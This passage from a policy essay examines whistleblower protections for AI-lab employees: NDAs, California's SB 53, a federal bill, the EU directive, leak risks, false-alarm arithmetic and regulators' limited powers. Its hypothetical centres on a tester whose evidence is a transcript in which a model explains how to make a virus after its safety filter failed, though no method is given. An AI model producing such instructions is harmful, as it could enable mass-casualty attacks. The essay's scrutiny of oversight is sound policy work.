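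Wynn-Williams also said "ban NDAs", and a literal ban would go too far for AI labs, which have good reasons to keep some technical details secret. Voiding NDAs and bans on criticism only where they cover safety concerns would leave most of those details protected. British workers can already report dangers under section 43J, even if they signed their contracts years ago. A wider law would mainly let workers express opinions and speak publicly without first working out whether each statement qualifies for protection.

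### Leaks, false alarms and officials who can't judge

Labs have good reason to fear that whistleblowers will release dangerous information. The tester's best evidence may be a transcript in which the model explains how to make the virus. If she sends it to a government office with poor security, her report could cause the harm she wanted to prevent.

American laws reduce the risk of exposing a lab's secrets by directing whistleblowers to officials. Trade-secret immunity requires them to report in confidence and doesn't excuse breaking into files. However, LawAI found that California's external reporting channels have no requirements for anonymity or confidentiality. LawAI describes this as a danger to whistleblowers, but it also endangers the lab's secrets. The federal bill would let whistleblowers report to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, whose offices are unlikely to be equally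 secure.

Better channels would answer this objection more fully than narrower rights would. The tester can usually report that the filter failed, and how often, without including the recipe. An agency could ask for this summary first and inspect the transcript at the lab. Blocking reports altogether could lead to worse leaks, because a frightened employee with no lawful channel may send everything to a journalist.

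Employers also worry about mistaken reports. Suppose one release in 20 is dangerous, and a tester recognises 80% of the dangerous releases but wrongly objects to 10% of the safe ones. Over 100 releases, she would report four of the five dangerous ones and nine or ten of the 95 safe ones. Only about 30% of her reports would be right, even though she was competent and honest.

Her reports could still be worth having despite the false alarms. If each false alarm cost $1 million to investigate, they would cost less than $10 million in total, and she would identify four dangerous releases, each of which might do $1 billion of damage. These figures are invented, and the balance would be worse if officials delayed every release she reported. This is a reason to let officials investigate a report before acting on it, and to protect people whose beliefs are reasonable even when they turn out to be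 wrong.

Employees could also misuse a rule that protected almost any complaint. Gitau and colleagues want the law to presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, as California's general law already does. An employee who expected to be fired for poor work could then file a report to protect herself. The employer could rebut the presumption with evidence, such as earlier performance reviews, but doing so would take time and money.

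The hardest objection to answer is that officials may not know what to do with a good report. LawAI writes that California's attorney general and its Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from labs, need specialised expertise. The emergency office also lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. So the tester could risk her career to inform someone who has no power to delay the release.

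Europe has the better arrangement, at least in law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. Britain's AI Security Institute has experts who can test a model but no legal power to stop its release. An agency that lacks either expertise or legal power may have to rely on the lab's own account of the danger.

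An employee who isn't sure her concern is serious can use AIWI's Third Opinion service to question independent experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information. This could stop some mistaken reports before they reach an agency, but an expert who can't see the test results can only judge her reasoning.

### Telling the public or another lab

Most American protection covers only reports to officials or to people inside the company. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. The federal bill doesn't mention public disclosure, and neither measure lists outside evaluators as recipients of protected reports. Anything Tomek Korbak told METR before OpenAI fired him would not in itself have counted as a report to an official.

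The EU directive allows a worker to go public if she has reported to an authority and it did not take appropriate action in time, usually within three months. She can go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public. Gitau and colleagues propose similar conditions for the American bill, with an exception for classified information. They would also protect someone who reasonably believed that reporting through official channels would be futile. That condition is easy to meet when no agency has the power to act, so it could make public disclosure an ordinary option for AI insiders. Labs would probably oppose it for that reason, but creating an agency with that power would be a better response.

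None of these laws gives a researcher a dependable way to warn another lab. Suppose the tester learns that a common evaluation misses a dangerous ability, and that a friend at a competing lab is about to rely on that evaluation. She may be able to tell the attorney general, but her NDA and trade-secret law still apply if she warns her friend. British law might protect that warning in an extreme case, but she would be taking a serious legal risk.

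Some of what labs report to California may reach their competitors indirectly. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. Another lab could learn from the summary that filters are failing, but probably not which test would have revealed the problem.
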